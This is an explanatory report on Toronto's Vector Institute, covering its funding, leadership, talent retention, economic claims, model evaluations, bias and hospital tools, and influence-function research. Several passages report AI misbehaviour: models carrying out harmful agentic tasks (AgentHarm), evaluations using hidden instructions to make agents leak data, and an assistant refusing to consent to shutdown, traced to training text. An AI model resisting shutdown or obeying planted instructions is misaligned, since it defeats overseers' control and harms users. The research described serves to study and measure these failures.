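# The Vector Institute in Toronto and its work on trustworthy and safe AI

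## Who founded the Vector Institute, who pays for it and what it does

The Vector Institute is a nonprofit organisation in Toronto that supports research in artificial intelligence (AI), trains people to work with it and helps companies and hospitals use it. It opened in March 2017 with money from the Canadian government, the province of Ontario and about thirty companies. Most of its scientific work comes from professors who hold their main posts at universities or hospitals and also belong to Vector. A smaller in-house staff builds software and runs tests. The distinction matters when assessing Vector's work on AI safety, because the institute can direct its own engineers but not a professor's laboratory.

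A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots run on such models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Trustworthy AI is a wider and looser label, which Vector uses for work on privacy, security, fairness and reliability. A system can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a hospital model that does what its makers wanted may still leak patient records.

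### The founders and their money

The Vector Institute's founders wanted to attract and keep talent that American firms were pursuing, according to the BBC's *Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion*. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, fell out of favour after a promising start in the 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton kept working on them at the University of Toronto when most of the field thought the approach silly. By 2017 the method, now usually called deep learning, had improved speech recognition and computer vision so much that Google, IBM and Microsoft were competing for the people who understood it. Hinton was splitting his time between the university and Google. Foteini Agrafioti, who ran a machine-learning laboratory for the bank RBC, told the BBC, "I would hate to see one more professor moving south."

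*The Vector Effect*, Toronto Global's promotional page for the city region, names ten founding members in a group photograph. Seven were scientists: Hinton, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey, Raquel Urtasun, Sanja Fidler, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud. The other three came from business: Jordan Jacobs and Tomi Poutanen, who ran the AI start-up Layer 6 AI, and Ed Clark, a former chief executive of TD Bank. Hinton, now one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI, took the title of chief scientific adviser.

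Ontario contributed $50 million (all sums are in Canadian dollars), and more than 30 companies pledged over $80 million across ten years. The Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017) breaks down the corporate funding: eleven companies, including Google, NVIDIA and five Canadian banks and retailers, pledged $5 million each, another eleven pledged $2.5 million each, and small firms paid $20,000 a year. The release gives no federal figure for Vector alone, but the BBC put total funding at about $170 million, which suggests that the federal government contributed roughly $40 million. That money came from the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a $125 million federal programme announced the same month.

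In 2019 a new Ontario government under Doug Ford cut about $20 million of the funding the province had promised Vector. But the federal government renewed the national strategy in 2021 with $443.8 million over ten years, some of it for turning research into products. The Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials* show that the federal government was by then paying Vector considerably more than the province was. These are the latest audited accounts in its annual reports, since the 2025-26 report has no financial statements.

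| Revenue, $ million | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Federal, talent and research | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Federal, commercialisation | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Industry partners | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Investment income and other | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 35.3 | 36.9 |

Government grants provided about 60% of Vector's revenue in 2024-25, and companies provided about 25%. Vector spent $42.7 million that year and ran a deficit of $5.9 million, after a surplus of $1.4 million the year before. Nearly all of the deficit came from a new $5.4 million expense for the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment, the federal scheme behind Vector's new computing cluster. The institute had $48.4 million in net assets, enough to absorb the deficit.

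Vector's accounts don't list spending on safety separately. The largest item is research operations and academic partnerships, at $12.6 million. The AI Engineering team, Vector's own technical staff, cost $5.6 million. Some of both surely went to safety and trustworthiness, but the published figures don't show how much, so no one outside Vector can check whether its spending on safety has grown as it has talked more about safety.

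### Who runs it, and what membership means

Vector has had three chief executives. The first was Garth Gibson, a computer scientist, and Tony Gaffney followed him in 2021. Glenda Crisp took over on April 21, 2025. She had been head of data and analytics at Thomson Reuters and had earlier spent 17 years at TD Bank (Vector Institute, 2025). Both companies are founding sponsors at the top level. Clark, the former head of TD, has chaired the board since the launch. These ties are not improper for a body that presents itself to industry as a partner, but they show that the institute leans toward industry.

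The scientific leadership has changed more often. Zemel was the first research director. Graham Taylor, an engineering professor at the University of Guelph, followed, first on an interim basis and then in full, according to the University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Institute Names U of G Engineering Prof Research Director*. Daniel Roy of the University of Toronto came next. Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo has been interim research director since January 2026, according to the Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26*, which still lists Roy as research director. Vector has also advertised for a scientific director to shape its research direction and report to Crisp.

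In 2025-26, Vector had 57 Faculty Members and 136 Faculty Affiliates, its two grades of membership for professors. Both groups keep their university or hospital jobs and gain access to Vector's premises, computers and community of colleagues and students. Forty-one of the Faculty Members also hold a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post with five years of dedicated federal money. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, awards the chairs and administers the research side of the national strategy. Members can live far from Toronto. Jeff Clune and Evan Shelhamer work at the University of British Columbia, and Frank Rudzicz works at Dalhousie University in Halifax. Members can also work for companies, and Fidler is a vice president of AI research at NVIDIA.

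The same arrangement explains the Vector Institute's large totals. The institute counts 1,488 researchers in its community, up from 962 a year earlier, but 1,176 of them are graduate or undergraduate students. It also counts 451 papers by affiliated people at leading conferences and journals in 2025-26. Many of these people would have written their papers without Vector, though perhaps with fewer computers and students.

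Vector is legally independent of the University of Toronto, though its founding scientists worked there and its offices are now on the university's Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus. Its counterparts are Mila in Montreal, which grew up around the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Amii in Edmonton. All three receive federal money through the strategy and take part in CIFAR's chairs programme, but each answers to its own board. A scientist holds the most prominent post at Mila, while Vector's public face is more often an executive. BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director* describes how Larochelle, a former head of a Google research laboratory, took the role once held by Bengio, his doctoral supervisor.

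### What Vector does with the money

The Vector Institute's *Core AI Research Areas* lists four areas: AI for health and scientific discovery, safe and trustworthy AI, fundamental machine learning, and generative models, which produce text, images or other content. The safety entry covers "both near-term and existential risks". Its topics range from privacy, fairness and robustness (whether a model still works when its inputs change or someone tampers with them) to alignment and the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. The entry describes what members may work on but doesn't commit the institute to any specific work.

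Much of the rest of Vector's work is training. It has approved 28 master's programmes at 13 Ontario universities, though it does not grant degrees itself, and it gives some of their students scholarships of $17,500. It awarded 120 scholarships in 2025-26 and has awarded more than 800 since 2018. The number for 2026-27 is 100, according to GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases*.

Vector offers companies courses, joint projects and access to graduates they might hire. In 2025-26 it trained 5,343 people from industry and ran 17 joint projects with its sponsors. Its FastLane programme included more than 294 start-ups in March 2026, and HealthSpark, for which the federal government has announced $3.5 million, does similar work for health companies. One HealthSpark case bears directly on safety. MedMe Health wanted to use an AI voice agent to handle patients' calls to pharmacies, but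 the agent could give medical advice, mishandle private information or fail to understand some accents. Vector helped the company build stress tests for those failures so that it could fix them before launch.

Success stories of this kind need careful reading. According to the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25*, models from PAVE AI, a company that uses software to inspect vehicles, read odometers and identification numbers with 98% accuracy. According to the next year's report, the models improved accuracy by 98%. That is a different and much stranger claim, and the first is presumably right.

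Vector brings together its researchers and sponsors at an annual conference called Remarkable. The 2026 conference, held on February 19 and 20, drew more than 1,500 people in person and online, compared with more than 2,000 the year before. It included talks on new methods and sessions on corporate use and intellectual property. Nearly a fifth of the 60 research posters were about medicine and health.

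Vector's newest large project is Killarney, a computing cluster for AI research that it opened to scientists across Canada. Training and testing modern models takes thousands of hours on specialised chips, and academics have long had far fewer of these chips than companies. Vector reports that the cluster tripled computing capacity in a year. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists a $19.7 million agreement with Vector, from April 2025 to March 2029, to add a research cluster of this sort. The agreement began just after the accounting year in which Vector recorded its $5.4 million of compute costs, so timing may explain part of that year's deficit.

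Killarney is part of a wider push for "sovereign" computing, meaning machines under Canadian control, so that researchers and firms do not depend on American cloud companies. The 2025 federal budget set aside $925.6 million for such computing across the country, and Prime Minister Mark Carney visited Vector soon afterwards. Clark and Crisp have both pressed for more, and the 2026 federal AI strategy sets further goals for Vector.

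### Has it kept researchers in Canada?

Raquel Urtasun's career shows how hard it is to judge whether Vector met its original aim. Urtasun, one of the founders, joined the American company Uber in 2017, weeks after Vector opened, but the self-driving car laboratory she ran for Uber was in Toronto. When Uber sold its self-driving business, she stayed in the city and in 2021 started Waabi, which develops driving software for trucks. She is still a professor at the University of Toronto and a Vector Faculty Member.

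Waabi does most of its testing in simulation because testing a heavy truck on public roads is slow, and the situations that matter most for safety, such as a car cutting in at speed, are rare and dangerous to stage. It records a real drive with cameras and laser sensors, and a neural network reconstructs the scene from the recording, with the background and each vehicle as separate pieces. Engineers can then move a car, add one or make one brake. The simulator works out what the truck's sensors would have picked up in the altered scene, the driving software reacts, and the simulator computes the next moment from that reaction. The software's decisions therefore change what happens next, which they could not do in a replay of the recording.

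The simulation's usefulness depends on how closely it matches the road. Waabi measures this by driving a real truck through a situation, running the same software through a digital copy of that situation and comparing the two paths. In 2025 the company reported a match of 99.7%. That is a strong result for the situations it compared, but weaker evidence of accuracy in situations nobody has thought to record.

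Jimmy Ba was a Toronto professor, a Vector Faculty Member and the co-inventor of Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a neural network during training. In 2023 he co-founded xAI, Elon Musk's AI company in California, which makes the chatbot Grok. He left xAI in February 2026, and Vector's list of Faculty Members for 2025-26 does not include him. If Vector was meant to stop people of his calibre from building American companies, it failed in his case, and it is not obvious what a nonprofit institute could have offered him instead.

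Two departures are too few to show a trend, and researchers also move to Toronto. Colin Raffel, a specialist in language models, says Vector's reputation and computers made his move there attractive. The number of Faculty Members rose from 47 to 57 in the year to March 2026. All 14 newcomers have posts at Ontario universities, and professors can join Vector without moving, so the increase may not mean that the province gained talent. Over the same year, the number of Faculty Members with CIFAR chairs fell from 44 to 41.

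The record looks better for students. Among employed graduates of the approved master's programmes, 91% stayed in Ontario. Crisp cites this as the share of "Vector-trained" graduates who choose to build careers in the province, which is generous to Vector, since the universities taught them. The figure also covers master's graduates in general, whereas the founders worried about the small number of scientists whom Google would recruit from across the border.

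### The economic case and its weak points

Vector also justifies itself by pointing to the wealth that AI brings. In 2025 it commissioned an estimate of this from the consultancy Deloitte Canada, which has sponsored Vector since 2017. The Vector Institute's *New study reveals AI's $100B economic impact across Canada* (2025) reports that jobs related to AI added between $42 billion and $52 billion to Ontario's economy over five years, and between $82 billion and $100 billion to Canada's. Deloitte projects a further $122 billion in Ontario and $298 billion nationally over the decade to 2035, by which time it expects average wages in the province to be $1,028 a year higher. McIntyre (2025), in the business publication The Logic, called the data one of the clearest pictures yet of AI's effect on the Canadian economy.

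The study does not establish that any of this is due to Vector. The Vector Institute's *The Economic Impact of Public Investment and Growing Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* includes a note that it is neither a full cost-benefit analysis nor an attribution study. This means Deloitte did not examine how much of the activity would have happened without the public money, or what else that money could have bought. Vector's leaders have been less careful. In the latest annual report, Crisp states that AI has already contributed $100 billion, the top of Deloitte's range, and describes the projections as "built on the work happening in this report".

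In the Vector Institute's yearly survey of Ontario's AI economy, the number of new AI jobs fell from 17,196 in 2024-25 to 5,813 in 2025-26, and the number of AI jobs that employers retained fell from 39,327 to 23,305. The Vector Institute (2026) evidently regards the figures as comparable, since it reports the drop in new jobs as 66%. It warned that it had tracked some measures differently in 2022-23, but that does not affect these two years. *Ontario's AI Ecosystem Snapshot 2025/2026* (2026) attributes the decline to fewer technical roles in building core technology and mentions no new method.

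Still, the series is too erratic to rely on heavily, and it rests largely on surveys of executives. The Vector Institute's *AI Ecosystem in Ontario on a strong growth trajectory* (2022) put the count for 2021-22 at over 22,000, three times that of the year before. By 2023-24 it was down to about 8,500, then it doubled, and then it fell by two thirds. Real labour markets rarely change like that. The latest fall probably reflects a real change in technical hiring, but the exact size of that change is unknown. The annual report gives the 5,813 without the percentage change, though it includes the change for new companies, investors and venture capital, all of which rose. Crisp's message leads instead with the 71,167 people whose work requires skills to build or use AI. That number rose by 61% and includes a great many people who only use the tools.

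Another objection is that foreign companies may end up owning the results. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the company behind the BlackBerry phone, has argued for years that Canada pays for research while foreign companies collect the patents and the resulting profits. Vector is an obvious target for this criticism because Google and NVIDIA have been among its largest sponsors from the start, and several of its best-known scientists have worked for American firms while holding Canadian chairs. Sponsorship alone does not give a company the rights to a professor's invention. A company is more likely to gain them by employing the professor, because an employer normally owns what its staff invent on the job, and a professor with two jobs can do the profitable work for the company.

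Vector cannot answer him with its patent figures. It reports 257 AI patents in 2025-26, but it counts patents granted to inventors in Canada, and a patent whose inventor lives in Toronto may belong to a company in California. Vector can point instead to its work with small Canadian firms. It has extended an agreement with Intellectual Property Ontario, a provincial agency, that gives eligible companies quicker access to advice and to money for filing patents. This helps start-ups protect their own inventions but does not change the professors' second jobs.

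## The tests and tools that Vector's own staff build

Vector directs its AI Engineering team, so the team's output is the best guide to what the institute itself does about safety. Most of that output is software. Some of it scores other organisations' models, some checks text and images for bias, and some is for hospitals.

### Eleven models and sixteen benchmarks

In April 2025 Vector published its first State of Evaluation study, which tested 11 language models on 16 benchmarks. Five engineers did the work, according to Hemmadi (2025) in The Logic. Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) lists six closed models, available only through a company's service: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other five were open models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Large from France, Cohere's Command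 R+ from Canada, and Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from China.

Most of the benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. The questions cover grade-school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the content of images. The rest are "agentic" benchmarks, in which the model has to complete a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Vector used a simple loop called ReAct for these, in which the model reasons about what to do, takes an action, receives the result and repeats.

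The raw scores are in a file in *Test*, a revision that jwilles proposed to the leaderboard's code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. (John Willes led the study.) OpenAI's reasoning models did best on most of the hard questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 75.5%, DeepSeek-R1 70.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61.0%. Command R+ scored 31.9%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. DeepSeek-R1 came within a point of o1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of advanced knowledge, so the best open model was already close to the best closed one. The easy tests did little to distinguish the models. Ten of the 11 scored above 97% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

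Questions about images were harder, especially when the models had no answers to choose from. On MMMU, which mixes pictures and text, o1 scored 80.6% on multiple-choice questions but 69.8% on open-ended ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped from 64.8% to 41.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 57.0% to 17.0%.

The agentic results matter most for safety.

| Score, % | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
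|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 41.1 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 16.6 | 13.8 |
| InterCode-CTF (hacking puzzles) | 84.8 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 52.9 |
| In-House-CTF (hacking puzzles) | 46.2 | 61.5 | 38.5 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified (fixing software) | 0.4 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks, lower is safer) | 8.8 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| AgentHarm-Benign (harmless tasks) | 72.4 | 80.1 | 54.3 | 82.5 | 59.6 |

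All five did very badly at fixing software, more because of the loop than because of the models. Anthropic had reported 49% for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same benchmark, using a setup designed for coding. Vector's engineers sensibly concluded that specialised work needs specialised tools around the model. The gap between 6.7% and 49% also means that a low score in this kind of test is not evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because someone with a better setup may get much better results from the same model.

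AgentHarm comes closest to measuring safe behaviour. It gives a model a harmful request and scores how much of the task the model carries out. A model can score low because it refuses or because it is incompetent, and its score on a harmless version of the task helps distinguish the two. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 29% on the harmful tasks and GPT-4o scored 50%, but Gemini was also worse at the harmless ones. Dividing the harmful score by the harmless one, a crude adjustment, gives 0.49 for Gemini and 0.61 for GPT-4o, a much smaller difference. The ratio is 0.18 for Claude and 0.12 for o1, so their advantage does seem to come from refusing.

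### How far to trust the study

Vector's article does not quite match the data. It describes the agentic tests as challenging for all 11 models, but the data file has agentic scores for only five. The file includes results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which the article does not list, and has none for Qwen2.5. The article also names OSWorld, a test of computer use, among the 16 benchmarks, but Vector Institute's *Evaluation Leaderboard* has no such test.

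Each score links to a log of what the model was asked and how it answered, so anyone can check it. Few companies offer as much when they announce a model. Some of the links look wrong, though. DeepSeek-R1's link for ARC-Easy carries the name of Command R+'s log, dated October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1. The score may still be right, but nobody can confirm it from that link. The Vector Institute also gives instructions for rerunning the whole evaluation, which is a better check for those who can pay for it.

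Vector calls the study independent. Google is one of Vector's largest sponsors, Cohere is a smaller one, and Wenhu Chen, a Vector Faculty Member, developed two of the benchmarks. These ties don't seem to have biased the results, since Cohere's model, Command R+, came last on 10 of the 12 tests it took.

A bigger problem is that the newest test runs in the file date from February 2025, and Vector does not appear to have added any since. Newer models have replaced all the ones it tested, so the leaderboard is now of historical interest. Victor Zhong, the Faculty Member behind OSWorld, warned in Vector's article that evaluations go out of date quickly and that keeping them current takes money and effort.

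Even a current leaderboard of this sort would provide little evidence about whether a model is safe, because most of the benchmarks measure ability. A model that scores high on the hacking puzzles could help a company find holes in its own systems, but it could also help criminals. The study shows what some models could do in one setup and how often they complied with one set of harmful requests. It does not test whether a model would deceive its users or behave differently if it detected signs of a test.

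### Inspect Evals

The study used Inspect Evals, a shared library of benchmarks that may stay useful longer than the study's results. Two laboratories can get different scores on nominally the same benchmark because they word the instructions differently or mark the answers by different rules. Inspect Evals is meant to reduce this problem by packaging each benchmark's questions, instructions and marking rules together as ready-made code. A researcher installs the package, names a model and starts the test with one command. The library runs on Inspect AI, a framework that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built and released for free.

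In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire credits Vector and the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact with working closely with the UK institute on the library. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports that the library held more than 70 evaluations by July 2025. Some cover safety in much more depth than anything on Vector's leaderboard. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* describes one that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure to lie, and another that uses hidden instructions to try to make AI agents leak data.

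Vector claims a "leading role" in developing the library. It was one of the three founders, but others have maintained it since. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* describes a joint project that Arcadia's engineers later managed. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library, and the nonprofit's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* mentions Vector only as a contributor at the founding. Still, helping to start a tool that safety researchers in several countries use is probably more valuable than a leaderboard that was out of date within months.

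### What "similar" means

Much of Vector's work on trustworthy AI concerns bias, and two people with ties to the institute helped write one of the field's best-known definitions of fairness. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel proposed that a fair system must treat similar people similarly. They wrote the condition as

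D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M is the system that makes a decision about each of them. M(x) is the set of probabilities M gives to the possible outcomes for person x. D measures how far apart M(x) and M(y) are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of that decision. D can be no greater than d.

Suppose a bank's software approves Anna's loan with probability 0.8 and Ben's with probability 0.5. With only two outcomes, a natural choice for D is the difference between these probabilities, which is 0.3. Anna and Ben have almost the same income and repayment record, so a measure based on those two facts might put them 0.1 apart. Since 0.3 is larger, the bank is treating Ben unfairly and has to bring the two probabilities closer together. But if the bank also counts their neighbourhoods, and this puts them 0.4 apart, the same decisions pass.

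Only d has changed, not Anna, Ben or the software. If neighbourhood is a good predictor of race, the second measure allows discrimination and counts it as fair. Mathematics cannot determine which measure is right, so the five researchers suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set it in public, where others could challenge it. Once d is fixed, the condition does rule out some ways of deciding. A strict cut-off usually fails, for instance, because it gives opposite answers to two people just on either side of it.

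The paper appeared five years before Vector opened, so it is not the institute's work. Zemel, who later became Vector's first research director, and Pitassi are now professors at Columbia University in New York, the kind of move Vector's founders hoped to prevent.

### HumaniBench

Vector's own staff have taken a more practical approach to bias, but their work raises the same question about who sets the measure. *HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that take both images and text. The team, mostly from Vector, collected about 1,500 news photographs from 2024 and turned them into about 32,000 test items. The items cover seven tasks, including describing a scene, picking out a person, answering in 11 languages and writing a sympathetic caption.

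GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the captions, labels and questions. Ten volunteers with backgrounds in computer science, ethics, social science and psychology then corrected or rejected them. Accuracy scores come from comparing a model's answer with the approved one. Another language model scores the vaguer qualities, including bias, harmful content and empathy. The results are then used to rank models on seven principles, including fairness, ethics and robustness.

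GPT-4o came first overall and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash second, but Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, led on fairness. When asked to point to a person or object in a picture, GPT-4o failed to mark any location for 73% of the pictures. It kept 62% of its accuracy when the team blurred or otherwise damaged the images. In scene description, the judge found bias in 0.9% of GPT-4o's answers and 19.3% of Llama 3.2's. Most models also did somewhat worse in languages such as Tamil and Punjabi than in English.

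There are several reasons to treat the rankings with caution. The model that drafted the test also ranked first, and human checking may not have removed all of the advantage it gained from drafting it. The team did not report how often the judging model agreed with people. It also describes rescaling each measure so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, but the published scores for language run only from 49.1 to 62.5, so the team does not seem to have rescaled them.

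The treatment of race is the most troubling part. One sample question shows an athlete and asks which ethnic background he might represent, judging by his appearance and outfit. The model answer is "African descent", based on dark skin and tightly curled hair. A model that declines to guess isn't penalized for bias, but its answer is marked wrong. Models averaged 59.8% on questions about race in the first task, against 66.9% on age, and the team counts this as a shortfall in fairness. Some of it may be reasonable caution, since many people would say that software shouldn't guess a stranger's race from a photograph at all.

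### UnBias-Plus

UnBias-Plus, released in June 2026, both assesses text for bias and rewrites it. Shaina Raza, who leads this line of work at Vector, had earlier helped build a similar program for news articles. *Dbias* (Raza, Reji and Ding, 2022) describes how that program finds biased words, hides them and suggests replacements. UnBias-Plus uses a language model for the whole process. In *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) further trained two small open models from the Qwen family. The user pastes in a passage, and the model returns each phrase it labels as biased, with the type of bias, severity, explanation and replacement. It also writes a neutral version of the full text.

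The team tested it on 350 samples from a collection of news text that experts had already labelled, half of them biased. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. By this measure, the larger model removed 60.6% of the bias and the smaller one 57.5%. The smaller model caught more of the biased words, 85% against 71%, but it also mistook unbiased passages for biased ones far too often. Its median score for recognising unbiased passages was 2 out of 5, while the larger model's was 5. An editor using the smaller model would spend a lot of time rejecting changes to unbiased sentences.

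These results are modest and hard to judge because the team did not compare the program with any other or ask people to rate the rewrites. The team has released the training data, but the paper does not describe it. Radwan and colleagues call the toolkit open source, but its licence covers only academic users and Vector's sponsors and partners. Most programmers would not call that open source, and the licence seems to exclude users such as local newspapers.

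Suppose an article refers to "illegal immigrants" and the software proposes "undocumented immigrants". Some readers will see this as a correction and others as a political edit. No neutral word would satisfy both groups, so whoever labelled the training examples has in effect chosen a side, as the bank did when it chose d. Radwan and colleagues recommend using the program to assist a human reviewer, not as the final authority, and they accept that the same phrase can mean different things in different communities. This advice is right, but it would be easier to follow if users could see whose judgements the program was trained on.

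### Hospital tools and the evidence from patients

In health, the AI Engineering team has worked on the problem of models becoming less accurate when patient data changes after training. This can happen when a hospital switches to a new laboratory test or starts admitting people with a new disease. Staff may not notice that predictions have got worse for weeks, because they have to wait to see what happens to each patient.

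CyclOps, an open-source package from Vector, looks for the change in the incoming data instead. It takes a sample of the records the model learned from and a sample of recent ones, and boils each record down to a few numbers. It then tests whether the two samples could plausibly have come from the same population. One such test is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

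The function k measures how alike two records are, E is the average, x and x′ are old records, and y and y′ are new ones. The result is above zero if records within each group resemble one another more than old records resemble new ones. To test whether the result could be due to chance, the software can repeatedly shuffle the two samples together, split them at random, and count how often the result is as large. A positive result is a reason to check the model, but it doesn't prove that the model has failed, since patients can change in ways that don't affect its predictions.

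CRISPNAM-FG predicts which patients with diabetes will develop serious foot problems after leaving hospital. Dhanesh Ramachandram of Vector and colleagues at Ontario hospitals developed it in 2025 and applied it to patients from 29 hospitals in the province. Some patients die before any foot problem appears, and a model that ignores these deaths will overestimate the risk to the others. CRISPNAM-FG therefore uses a statistical method called Fine-Gray to estimate the chance of each event while allowing for the other.

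It is also built so that a doctor can see where a prediction comes from. A small neural network handles each fact about the patient separately, and the model adds up the results:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood sugar) + f₃(kidney function) + …

The facts named here are examples. Each f can be drawn as a curve, so a doctor can see how the risk rises with age and object if the curve makes no medical sense. An ordinary neural network mixes all its inputs together, so a doctor can't inspect them separately in this way. However, a plain sum can miss combinations, such as two conditions that are much worse together than apart. In the team's tests, the model performed about as well as less transparent ones.

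Tests on old records can't show whether patients do better when a hospital uses a model. Vector publishes a Health AI Implementation Toolkit for hospitals that want to start using one, but the best local evidence on outcomes comes from CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. It monitors patients' vital signs and laboratory results and alerts staff when someone is at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. Amol Verma and colleagues reported in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2024 that, on the general medicine ward, deaths among patients not in palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% after the hospital introduced it. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that the risk of death was 26% lower.

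CHARTWatch probably saved lives, but the study does not prove it. The study was not a randomised trial, and the periods it compared fell on either side of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the researchers also compared the ward with others in the hospital that did not receive alerts, the estimated reduction was 21%, with a margin of error that included no benefit.

The data science team at Unity Health Toronto, the hospital network that includes St. Michael's, developed CHARTWatch and ran it on the wards. Vector did not build it. The clearest link is Muhammad Mamdani, who led the Unity Health team and was also a Vector Faculty Affiliate.

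## Safety research by Vector's professors

Vector's professors choose their own topics, and some do part of their safety research at companies. Roger Grosse, one of the institute's founders, is a Toronto professor and a member of the alignment team at the American company Anthropic.

### Tracing behaviour back to the training data

Grosse wants to know which training examples are responsible when a model does something surprising. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how the model would differ if an example were deleted from its training data. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model without the example and comparing the two versions, which is impractical for a model trained on billions of passages.

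A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, written together as θ. Training searches for the values of θ that make the average error on the training examples as small as possible. Suppose one example, z, now counts for slightly more than the others. The effect on some output f is roughly proportional to

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the model's error on z, and ∇L is the direction in parameter space that increases this error fastest. The minus sign reverses the direction because giving z more weight makes training reduce the error on z. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse makes the move small in directions where the average error rises steeply and large where it rises slowly. ∇f converts the move into a change in the output.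 The estimated change from one extra copy of z among N examples is this influence divided by N.

The simplest model has one parameter and predicts the average of 100 numbers. If the average is 5 and someone adds a second copy of a 15 already on the list, the formula with squared error gives a rise in the average of (15 − 5)/100, or 0.1. The actual rise is 0.099.

The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has found a single best setting of the parameters, which it rarely does, and it uses the Hessian, which has 52 billion rows and columns for a model with 52 billion parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation manageable with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately.

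Their best-known example was an AI assistant that refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared strings of words with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. In the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a scene in which Hal, a fictional ship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came mainly from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. They also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order.

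This was a landmark, but those models are now old, and the team checked its estimates against a mathematical stand-in for retraining instead of actually retraining the models. It was also Anthropic's project. In his talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) described himself as a visiting researcher there, working with two of his students. Of the 17 authors, only those three listed Vector as an affiliation.

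One of his newer papers, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it over a few hundred small steps. To supply the missing check, the team retrained models on 100 random halves of the data and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a useless one, was around 0.5 in many settings. It often rose to 0.6 when they averaged estimates from several training runs. On an image-recognition network it reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the older method. The largest language model tested was GPT-2, from 2019, and even there the team had to fine-tune 1,000 copies to get the true answers.

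Training also involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Cambridge, Toronto and others, therefore aims to predict the whole range of models that training might produce. In one small experiment, removing a certain data point made the predictions vary far more from run to run but barely changed their average, so looking only at averages would have missed the effect.

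The best test so far of whether influence functions can find the source of a particular behaviour had discouraging results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that taught a given fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right kind. For facts, the best figures were 35% and 26%, depending on the training data. In the Wikipedia model, two thirds of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. For words like "himself", influence functions scored at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%.

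These were small models, and the team trained each only once. A sentence about Paris may also in fact help a model learn that Paris is in France. But other researchers have similar doubts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, warn that judging influence from a single test example can favour similar wording over similar meaning. The 0.6 from Toronto doesn't resolve these doubts, because it measures how well the method predicts the effect of removing half the data. For now, an investigator would still need to check the passages that the method lists as influential.

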